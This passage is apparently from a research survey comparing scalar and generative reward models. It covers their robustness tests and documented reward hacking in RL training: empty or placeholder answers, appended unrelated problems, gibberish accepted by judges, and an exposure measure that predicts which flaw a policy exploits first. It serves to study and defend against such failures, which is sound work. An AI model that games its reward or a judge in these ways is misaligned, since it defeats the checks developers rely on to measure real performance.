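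The choice of pairs mattered more than their number. On RM-Bench, both kinds did best with the smallest set, the 8,063 pairs in languages other than English. The choice also affected Bradley-Terry models more. Their scores varied by 5.1 points across the four datasets on each benchmark, while the generative models' scores varied by 2.5 points on RM-Bench and 3.1 on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues observe that the generative model handles a mixture of different subsets better. Hong and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry models as sensitive to both the size and the coverage of the training data. These results support the claim about coverage but give little support to the claim about size.

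The same experiments link scalar models' well-known bias toward longer answers to their training data. The Bradley-Terry model trained on English pairs picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on other languages, the same change lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two models have the same architecture and loss. The model trained on other languages also scored 80.0% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the richer style. No generative model scored above 75.9% on these pairs, even with 32 votes.

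### The same starting model for both kinds

The generative models in that table had a head start, because only they began from a model with reasoning training. Wang and colleagues also trained a generative model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the Bradley-Terry models' own starting point. This table compares the three versions, all trained on the full HelpSteer3 set. The first five columns of scores are from RM-Bench:

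| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, from Llama | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative, from Llama | 66.7 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 91.4 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Generative, from the reasoning model | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

From the same starting model, the Bradley-Terry version scored 6 points higher than the generative version on RM-Bench and more than 15 points higher on JudgeBench, where the generative version scored barely above chance. Training the generative version to imitate rationales before reinforcement learning, as Think-RM did, might have helped. When the starting point was a reasoning model, the generative version scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model, but only because it did better on mathematics and code. It was no better on chat and safety.

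This comparison does not include a Bradley-Terry model that starts from the reasoning model. Training in mathematics and code may improve a network's internal representation of an answer, which would also help a scalar head. It is therefore unclear how much of the lead comes from writing out the reasoning and how much from a better starting model.

The generative models also had extra supervision and far more computing time. Their reward depended on predicting each answer's helpfulness score as well as the preference between the two, so they learned from labels that the Bradley-Terry loss does not use. Training on the full set took 3,264 node-hours (each node has eight H100 processors), compared with 30 for the Bradley-Terry model. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to spend the difference on more or better-chosen pairs. On JudgeBench, the generative model trained on the full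 set reached 78.6% with 32 votes, while the best 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork-Reward-V2, which used 26 million pairs, reached 80.0% in a single pass.

### Scalar models that borrow from generative ones

Some reward models keep the scalar head but add one feature of generative models, which helps show where an advantage comes from. CLoud (Ankner et al., 2024) writes a critique before its scalar head scores the answer. Mahan and colleagues report that CLoud's developers found benefits from reasoning similar to those they found themselves, though CLoud was trained on critiques from a separate, stronger model. If so, a reward model can benefit from reasoning without giving its verdict in words. But the scores of the CLoud version trained by DeepSeek's researchers hardly changed when the critiques did, which is a reason for caution. GRM, also a scalar model, continues to train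 on generating text but does not reason before scoring.

POLAR gives the scalar model more to read. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the idea that a reward model can measure how far a policy is from a desired one. Their model has a scalar head and uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but it scores an answer beside a reference answer to the same prompt. Training has two stages:

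1. **Telling policies apart.** The model sees answers from a large pool of language models. It learns to give a pair of answers from the same language model a higher score than a pair from different ones. If a₁ and a₂ come from one model and b comes from another, the loss is −ln σ( r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b) ). Nobody has to label anything, so the researchers could use up to 3.6 trillion tokens of text.
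2. **Learning human preferences.** Annotators rank three answers to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

The finished models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, beat much larger scalar models at predicting preferences. On science and engineering questions, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.0%, against 54.8% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. Dou and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the first stage, but their own ablation points elsewhere:

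| Version | Accuracy, 1.8 billion | Accuracy, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| No first stage | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| No first stage and no reference answer | 63.3 | 70.8 |

Removing the first stage barely changed accuracy, but also removing the reference answer lowered it by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger one. Most of the gain came from showing the model a good reference answer. Adding a reference answer to the prompt of two conventional reward models lowered their average accuracy by about 2 points, so a model needs training to use one.

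A generative judge that solves a problem before grading an answer writes its own reference, which could explain why long reasoning helps most in mathematics. However, comparison with a reference can heavily penalise a correct answer for departing from the reference's style. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the reference answer states in one sentence that "strawberry" contains three r's. The model ranked three other answers in a sensible order, giving −1.3 to a different one-sentence correct answer, −6.5 to a correct answer that spelled out the word and counted, and −9.5 to a short wrong answer.

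Dou and colleagues also claim that POLAR needs far fewer labels than an earlier Skywork reward model, with 150,000 examples compared to about 40 million. But elsewhere in the paper, they say the Skywork model was trained on 80,000 pairs, which would mean POLAR used almost twice as many labels.

The first stage did matter when the reward models were used to train a policy. Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model with PPO, starting from an average score of 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models, the average rose to 63.2 under the full method, 60.8 without the first stage, and 59.7 without either the first stage or the reference. The reward model trained without the first stage produced a weaker policy than the full method did, even though it was 0.2 points more accurate.

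## Errors found by testing reward models on misleading answers

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most for reward hacking, so researchers also test reward models on deliberately misleading answers. They add an attractive feature, such as a confident tone or a fake citation, to a bad answer and check whether the reward model ranks it above a good one. They do this without updating the reward model or training a policy.

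Failing such a test proves that a reward model has an error, but not that a policy would find it. A policy learns only from the answers it writes. A training run that samples eight answers to each of 31,000 prompts produces about 250,000 answers. If the policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a million attempts, and that rate doesn't change, the run has a 22% chance of producing at least one. Passing the test proves even less, because the test covers only the flaws its designers thought of.

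### Polished but flawed answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test for scalar reward models with 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked". For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys drafted or revised questions about law, policy and compliance, along with good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flaws include unsupported claims of authority, missing steps in the reasoning, and the removal of necessary caveats. The hacked answers are on average only 1% longer, so a preference for length can't explain many failures. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench, and their bad answers either address a different question or hide mistakes behind polished writing.

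The researchers tested eight open scalar models on 967 of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good answer, overall and in its worst category out of 13.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5 | 33.9 |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0 | 45.7 |
| GRM | 3 billion | 74.2 | 21.4 |
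| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8 | 65.7 |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0 | 43.5 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1 | 60.9 |
| FsfairX | 8 billion | 71.8 | 40.0 |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9 | 61.4 |

Model size alone predicted scores poorly. The two 8-billion-parameter models scored 12 points apart, and one of the 3-billion-parameter models beat the largest model. Within the InternLM2 family, though, the larger model scored 10 points higher.

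Five of the eight models scored below 50% in at least one category. Most of these results could be chance, since each category has only 46 to 134 test pairs, but two are too far below 50% to be explained that way. The smallest model preferred the good answer in only 21 of 62 pairs in one category of unsupported authority, and GRM preferred it in only 15 of 70 pairs where the bad answer left out caveats. GRM's error is especially worrying because a policy can easily start leaving out caveats. However, GPT-5-mini was told to write the bad answers, so the test doesn't measure how often a policy would write them.

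### Removing a flaw from the reward head

Liu and colleagues also propose a repair, HARVE, that changes only w, the weights with which the scalar head turns an answer's representation into a score. The method has three steps:

1. Take the three or four legal categories in which the model does worst, and find the training pairs in which it preferred the hacked answer.
2. For each category, average the difference between the hacked answer's representation and the good answer's. This gives a direction in the space of representations along which the model was fooled.
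3. Subtract from w its component along those directions, multiplied by a strength α.

The new weights are w − αPw, where P is the projection onto the space that these directions span. If the difference between two answers lies entirely in that space, the edit multiplies their score gap by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 removes the gap, while setting it to 1.25 turns a hacked answer's 2-point lead into a 0.5-point deficit. The researchers chose α between 1.10 and 2.50 for the eight models, so the edited heads penalise features that they used to reward.

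For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the same hacked pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. This table averages the results over the eight models, using the version with five ordinary pairs for each hacked one:

| Version | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| Edited head | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

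On the targeted flaws, the edit worked much better than fine-tuning, although it used only about 20 training pairs per category. The paper's text reports average gains of 21.1 points on targeted flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench, both smaller than its table implies. On other flaws, fine-tuning did slightly better, and three of the eight edited models became worse than the originals. The RM-Bench gain is less impressive than it looks, because RM-Mistral alone accounts for about half of it and the researchers considered RM-Bench results when they chose α. The edit also lowered GRM's accuracy on hard mathematics pairs from 36% to 29%.

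HARVE needs examples of a flaw to remove it, and it doesn't apply to a judge that outputs its verdict as text. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Generative judges can fail on much cruder inputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested them as verifiers, which see a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and reply yes or no to whether the response is correct. This should be easier than judging without a reference. The researchers had become suspicious when a policy in training kept earning reward for short phrases with no solution after them.

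The test used ten responses with no content. Each was blank, only punctuation, or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one. The questions came from five datasets ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of these responses it accepted as correct, and its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate for any one response on any one dataset.

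| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Omni-Judge (trained verifier) | 80.2 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
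| General-Verifier (trained verifier) | 67.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B was about as accurate as GPT-4o on VerifyBench but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The rates also depend on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of empty responses on one general dataset and 28% on olympiad problems, while GPT-o1 accepted 18% on school arithmetic and 0.4% on olympiad problems.

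Among Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently better at rejecting empty responses. The smallest accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary responses barely agreed with people's. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models best combined accuracy with resistance to empty responses.

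Removing the question from the prompt lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero. Without the question, the judge only compared the response with the reference. A capable judge that sees the question may solve the problem itself, find that the reference is right, and accept the response without properly checking it. This would also fit the largest models' high false-positive rates. Outside mathematics, however, a judge often needs the question, and on one general dataset removing it lowered the rate only from 62% to 50%.

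When Zhao and colleagues asked judges for written reasoning and took a majority of five verdicts, the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On school arithmetic, the smaller model's rate rose from 13% to 88%. The reasoning itself must have led the smaller model to accept responses it would otherwise have rejected, because taking a majority of five independent verdicts can raise an average rate by at most a fifth of its original value.

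### Order, length and tone

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in five languages, reports a preference for the first answer in every language. In English, the judges chose the first answer in both orders in 18.9% of comparisons and the second answer in both orders in 2.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite preference in Claude Haiku 4.5 when it compared summaries. The model's verdict changed with the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of these it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed with the order in only 142 comparisons, and it had almost no preference for either position.

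Newer judges may be largely free of position bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that five language models released in 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. However, the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, so results might differ with another prompt.

Position bias is also hard for a policy to exploit because the policy doesn't choose where its answer appears. A developer can cancel most of the bias by judging each pair in both orders, as GRAM does. Length and tone are more dangerous because the policy controls them. In the *PRIMEAPE* tests, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than people did.

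Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer without writing any text, much as GenRM does. All eight changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. Emotional tone affected them most. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models were more biased overall than the 2026 judges, which wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Writing the explanations may have reduced the judges' bias, but the two groups mostly start from different language models.

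### The same changes applied to both kinds

The failure rates on RewardHackBench and on empty answers aren't comparable. A scalar model scores answers rather than accepting or rejecting them, so an empty answer earns reward only if it outscores the policy's other answers. Ranking the two kinds of reward model requires testing both on the same inputs.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this with seven scalar and three generative models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. They altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. This table shows the average accuracy of each kind before and after some of the changes:

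| Change | Scalar, before | Scalar, after | Generative, before | Generative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers exchange formats | 88 | 78 | 92 | 81 |
| Comments praise the faulty code and criticise the correct code | 88 | 27 | 98 | 42 |
| Each program gains the other's code where it never runs | 88 | 33 | 98 | 64 |
| A simple cipher disguises the prompt | 86 | 60 | 93 | 80 |
| The prompt includes a copy of the good answer and an instruction to ignore it | 86 | 66 | 93 | 82 |
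| A role-play framing invites a harmful answer | 89 | 73 | 91 | 64 |

Both scalar and generative models were brittle. The generative models usually lost less accuracy, but two of the three have 70 billion parameters, while the largest scalar model has 27 billion. Skywork-Reward (scalar) and Skywork-Critic (generative) are a fairer comparison because one developer built both on Llama-3.1-8B. They did about equally badly with misleading comments (22% and 21%). The generative model did far better with the extra code (62% against 15%), and the scalar model did slightly better with the good answer copied into the prompt (82% against 79%).

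Results varied more between individual models than between generative and scalar models. The role-play framing lowered one generative model's score from 91% to 8% and one scalar model's from 87% to 32%, but barely affected either Skywork model. Wu and colleagues took the generative models' verdicts from the probabilities of the tokens for the two answers, so these results are weak evidence about generative models that write out their reasoning.

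In a larger and more recent study, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven scalar and eleven generative models. They started with human-labelled pairs of answers and used a language model to strengthen an irrelevant feature, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, in the worse answer and reduce it in the better one. For gender and race, they instead added a statement of the writer's identity to the better answer. They measured how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after these changes.

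The generative models' overall scores include three tests that don't apply to scalar models, such as swapping the answers' positions. The table therefore averages only the nine tests run on both kinds of model, weighted by the number of pairs in each test. Each figure is the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Kind | All nine | Length | Formatting | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
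| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | generative | 8.5 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | generative | 12.0 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | generative | 20.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Selene-1-Mini, 8B | generative, trained as a judge | 27.6 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 17.4 | 19.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | scalar | 11.4 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | scalar | 20.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

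Skywork-Reward-V2, the best scalar model, failed about half as often as Qwen3-8B, the generative model of the same size that it was built from. The four generative models trained specifically as judges did worse than Qwen3-8B, which had no such training, with failure rates of 28% to 52%. Only much larger general-purpose models matched or beat the best scalar models.

Training data again made a large difference among scalar models. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million selected pairs, failed about half as often as its predecessor. Another scalar model of the same size, built on Llama 3.1, matched the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 in accuracy on the unaltered pairs (83.1% and 83.0%) but failed twice as often after the changes. Scalar models were relatively vulnerable to mentions of the writer's identity. Mentioning the writer's race reversed 55% of one model's correct verdicts.

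The test may slightly favour generative judges, because for these nine features Zhou and colleagues kept only the altered pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a generative judge, still agreed with the human label. The failure rates also include some noise, since rewriting an answer can change a verdict for many reasons. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 changed from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243, a difference that chance could explain.

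### Training on known errors

Researchers can also search for errors automatically by generating many variations of an answer and keeping those that a reward model overrates. They can then add misleading answers, whether found by search or by hand, to the training data with the correct labels.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reject empty answers. The training set combined 160,000 verdicts that Qwen2.5-72B had given on ordinary responses with 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of empty responses before this training, 1.1% after training on the ordinary verdicts alone, and 0.1% after training on the full set. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ordinary verdicts, even though Qwen2.5-72B itself accepted two-thirds of empty responses. The cut-off solutions mainly removed the remaining weak spots, lowering the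 highest acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. VerifyBench accuracy hardly changed (95.0% and 94.5%).

None of the added examples matched the test phrases, so the judge generalized beyond the phrases it was trained on. However, Zhao and colleagues note that they covered only phrases that open a solution, and that later phrases, such as claims to have checked the result, might also mislead a judge.

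Scalar models can gain from similar training. Wu and colleagues trained one to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. Their loss is

loss = ( r(y) − s )² + α · ( r(y) − r(y′) )²

where s is the human rating and α is 10. On altered chat pairs, the loss of accuracy fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, and on reasoning pairs from 20.7 to 15.8. The gain extended well beyond paraphrases to changes that the model had not seen in training. It cost between 1.7 and 5.7 points of accuracy on the original pairs, however, and on altered safety pairs the new model was 2 points less accurate than the standard one.

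A generative model can also help train a more robust scalar reward model. Pairs like those in *RewardHackBench* take a lot of work to write by hand, but *RM-Distiller* (2026) trains a reward model with supervision from a generative teacher instead. On a benchmark of misleading answers, this model performed much better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry classifier, which relied on superficial features.

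## How policies come to exploit generative reward models during training

Other groups have recorded training failures similar to the one that prompted Zhao and colleagues' tests, in which a policy gave empty answers. One of these groups has found a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers for mathematics. The simplest kind is a program that uses fixed rules to compare the policy's final answer with a reference answer. The one they used in training almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 5% to 12% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers, depending on the dataset. For example, it might reject 45° when the reference answer is π/4. They therefore added a language model to re-examine every answer the rules rejected.

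They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against several of these combinations. One used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, without further training. Another used the same model after they had fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements, all of which agreed with GPT-4o. On the answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 68% to 73% and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) from 49% to 62%.

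At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions to provide a gold reward. For about 450 training steps, this gold reward stayed close to the fine-tuned verifier's reward. Then the verifier's reward jumped, the gold reward fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to write either a single symbol or a long string of meaningless characters. When the original model was the verifier, the two rewards stayed close.

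The fine-tuned verifier also failed on two other datasets. The table gives the test accuracy of the best checkpoint from each run, so it doesn't show the collapse that followed. General-Verifier is a language model that another group trained to check answers.

| Training questions | Rules only | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and fine-tuned verifier | Rewards diverge at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
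| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | step 200 |

On the science questions, even the best checkpoint was slightly worse than the untrained policy, which scored 36.4%.

Static tests give mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning made the verifier easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers on both the original and fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned version accepted empty symbols more often (29.5% against 23.6%) but gibberish about half as often (10.6% against 20.8%), even though gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy learned. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find the original version's flaws.

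The prompts also differed, because the fine-tuned verifier's included the question while the original's contained only the reference answer and the policy's answer. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question can sharply reduce the number of empty answers a judge accepts, so the prompt may explain part of the difference in results.

In another run, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B-Ia, a language model that gives its verdict without reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy did at least as well on a difficult competition as policies trained with the other verifiers. They argue that written reasoning gives a policy something to manipulate. They may be right, but xVerify was also trained on different data, and they report only one such run, which continued for about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

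### Judges that grade the wrong problem

A policy can also exploit a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three judges from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to check mathematical solutions without a reference answer. One gives only a final verdict, the second first marks each step right or wrong, and the third also writes a rationale for each step. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using the final verdict as the reward.

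The policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The judges graded the added problem and gave full reward. With the two judges that check solution steps, the average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With the judge that gives only a verdict, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. In all three cases, accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

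The verdict-only judge failed more slowly, which fits the idea that a longer judge output gives a policy more to exploit. But written rationales can't be the whole explanation, because the judge that marked steps without explaining them failed as quickly as the one that wrote rationales.

These judges were right about the problem they graded, so better mathematical ability would not have helped them. Rahman and colleagues fixed the failure with a program that withholds the reward unless the response contains exactly one final answer and nothing after it. The judge that writes rationales was useless without this rule, but with it raised the policy's average on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%. A policy rewarded for matching the reference answer reached 43.9%.

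Rewarding individual steps gave the policy more ways to exploit the reward. When 40% of the reward came from the share of steps that the judge marked correct, the policy split its work into ever smaller steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. When a different formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step.

### A judge that supplies the missing answer

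Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, found a failure that depends on the judge's written reasoning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas for questions taken from published machine-learning papers. The judge, a larger language model, compared each proposal with the original paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the two described essentially the same method and 0 otherwise.

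The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and levelled off near 1.0 by the eleventh. By then the policy wrote only a placeholder where its idea should have been. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea as it reasoned, found that this idea matched the abstract, and gave full reward. A scalar model could also overrate a placeholder, but it could not fill in the missing idea this way because it doesn't generate text.

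Salimi and colleagues found the exploit by reading answers that had earned full reward, and stopped it by changing the judge. In the final version of the judge, two copies of a language model debate whether the methods match, and a third decides. They tested it on 177 expert-labelled ideas, including some from runs in which the policy had exploited the judge. Precision rose from 85% with a single judge to 100%, while recall fell from 49% to 30%.

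The researchers accepted the lower recall because rewarding a bad idea does more damage in training than missing a good one. The perfect precision is less certain than it looks, because the reported recall and accuracy imply that only about 55 of the 177 ideas were good and that the final judge accepted about 17. The researchers had also used the same 177 ideas to choose among many earlier versions of the judge.

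### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

In all these cases, researchers learned about the flaw from a policy that had already exploited it. Another approach is to plant a known flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a study in which Xuekang Wang and colleagues (2026) added known biases to judges that grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They measured how soon a policy found each bias and how fast the exploitation then grew. Because the measurements come from training runs, a developer can't use them to predict which of a judge's existing flaws will matter in a run that hasn't started.

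Lyu and colleagues wanted to make that prediction in advance. Their reasoning is that training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They combine the two conditions into a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N · p · f

Here N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the probability that the starting policy writes a given pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of times per step that the pattern earns reward when training begins.

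Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, and the judge has two flaws:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2% | 0.5% |
| Times written per step | 5.12 | 1.28 |
| Share the judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.12 | 1.15 |

The policy should exploit pattern A before pattern B because A earns reward almost three times as often, even though B looks like the more serious flaw in a static test. At these rates, A would earn its 300th reward after 96 steps and B after 260. In practice, both would reach 300 sooner, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

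### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. The only reward was the verdict of judges that compared each answer with a reference. The researchers measured each judge's false-positive rate on 471 problems for each of 14 patterns, including empty symbols, gibberish and bare claims that the answer is correct.

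On its own, the policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They ran the fine-tuning three times, rotating the shares so that every pattern appeared once at each level. Because the shares did not depend on what the judges accepted, the researchers could separate the effect of how often the policy writes a pattern from the effect of how often a judge accepts it.

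They then measured how often each starting policy wrote each pattern and recorded the exposures before training. The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges:

- 24 runs paired four judges with hard and easy problems, using all three starting policies.
- 9 runs tested three more judges on hard problems.
- 3 runs used a policy without planted patterns.

A pattern counted as exploited once the share of all answers that were wrong, fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

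Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern the policy exploited. The last column uses the 24 runs with the first four judges and gives the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | First exploited pattern named correctly | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
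|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate thus predicts well which patterns are dangerous, since a policy gains nothing from a pattern that the judge always rejects. It is much worse at predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first. In 5 of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379 in the last column, which is worse than guessing.

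Exposure also helps explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' work. Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against both verifiers from that work. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and a stock opening phrase on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run against the original in which peak exposure passed the level at which exploitation occurred elsewhere.

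Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's false-positive rate for one string could differ by up to 67 points from its average for that type of answer. A developer therefore needs to test the exact strings that the policy writes rather than rely on the average.

### When exposure and the false-positive rate disagree

The main runs had an artificial feature, because planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues followed them with six runs in which only two patterns were planted, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. In each run the policy wrote one pattern more often while the judge accepted the other more often. This table shows one run from each of the three settings:

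| Judge | Higher-exposure pattern: written, accepted | Other pattern: written, accepted | Exposures | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.1%, 61% | 0.6%, 90% | 3.33 and 1.35 | 82 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5%, 69% | 0.7%, 86% | 4.33 and 1.46 | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.4%, 90% | 1.9%, 30% | 3.23 and 1.43 | 84 | 60 |

The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs. A prediction based only on the false-positive rate would have been wrong in four of them, and one based only on frequency would have been wrong in the other two.

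The predicted steps come from a curve fitted to the main runs, in which the time to exploitation was roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure. One would expect this if a policy has to collect a fairly fixed number of rewards before a pattern takes hold. That number ranged from 234 to 804 in the main runs. All six new cases fell within the predicted range, but about a third earlier than the central estimate. Exposure seems to predict the order of exploitation better than its exact timing.

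### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

Policies exploited judges only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, no policy exploited a judge, even when a pattern's exposure reached 9.4.

The judges weren't easier to fool on hard problems. They accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets. The difference comes from GRPO's comparison within each group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

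√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

Training can reinforce an exploit more strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer to earn reward, than on an easy one, where several correct answers also earn reward. When one answer in eight is accepted, its advantage is 2.47. When six are accepted, each has an advantage of 0.54.

Easy problems can even teach the policy to avoid a pattern. Lyu and colleagues propose a refined score that measures how much better a pattern does than the policy's average answer:

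p · (f − q₀) / √( q₀(1 − q₀) )

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. Take pattern A from the earlier example, which the judge accepts 61% of the time. If the judge accepts 21% of all answers, as it might on hard problems, the score is about 0.020. If it accepts 64%, as it might on easy ones, the score is about −0.001, because an ordinary answer is now more likely to earn reward than the exploit. In the main experiment this score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974).

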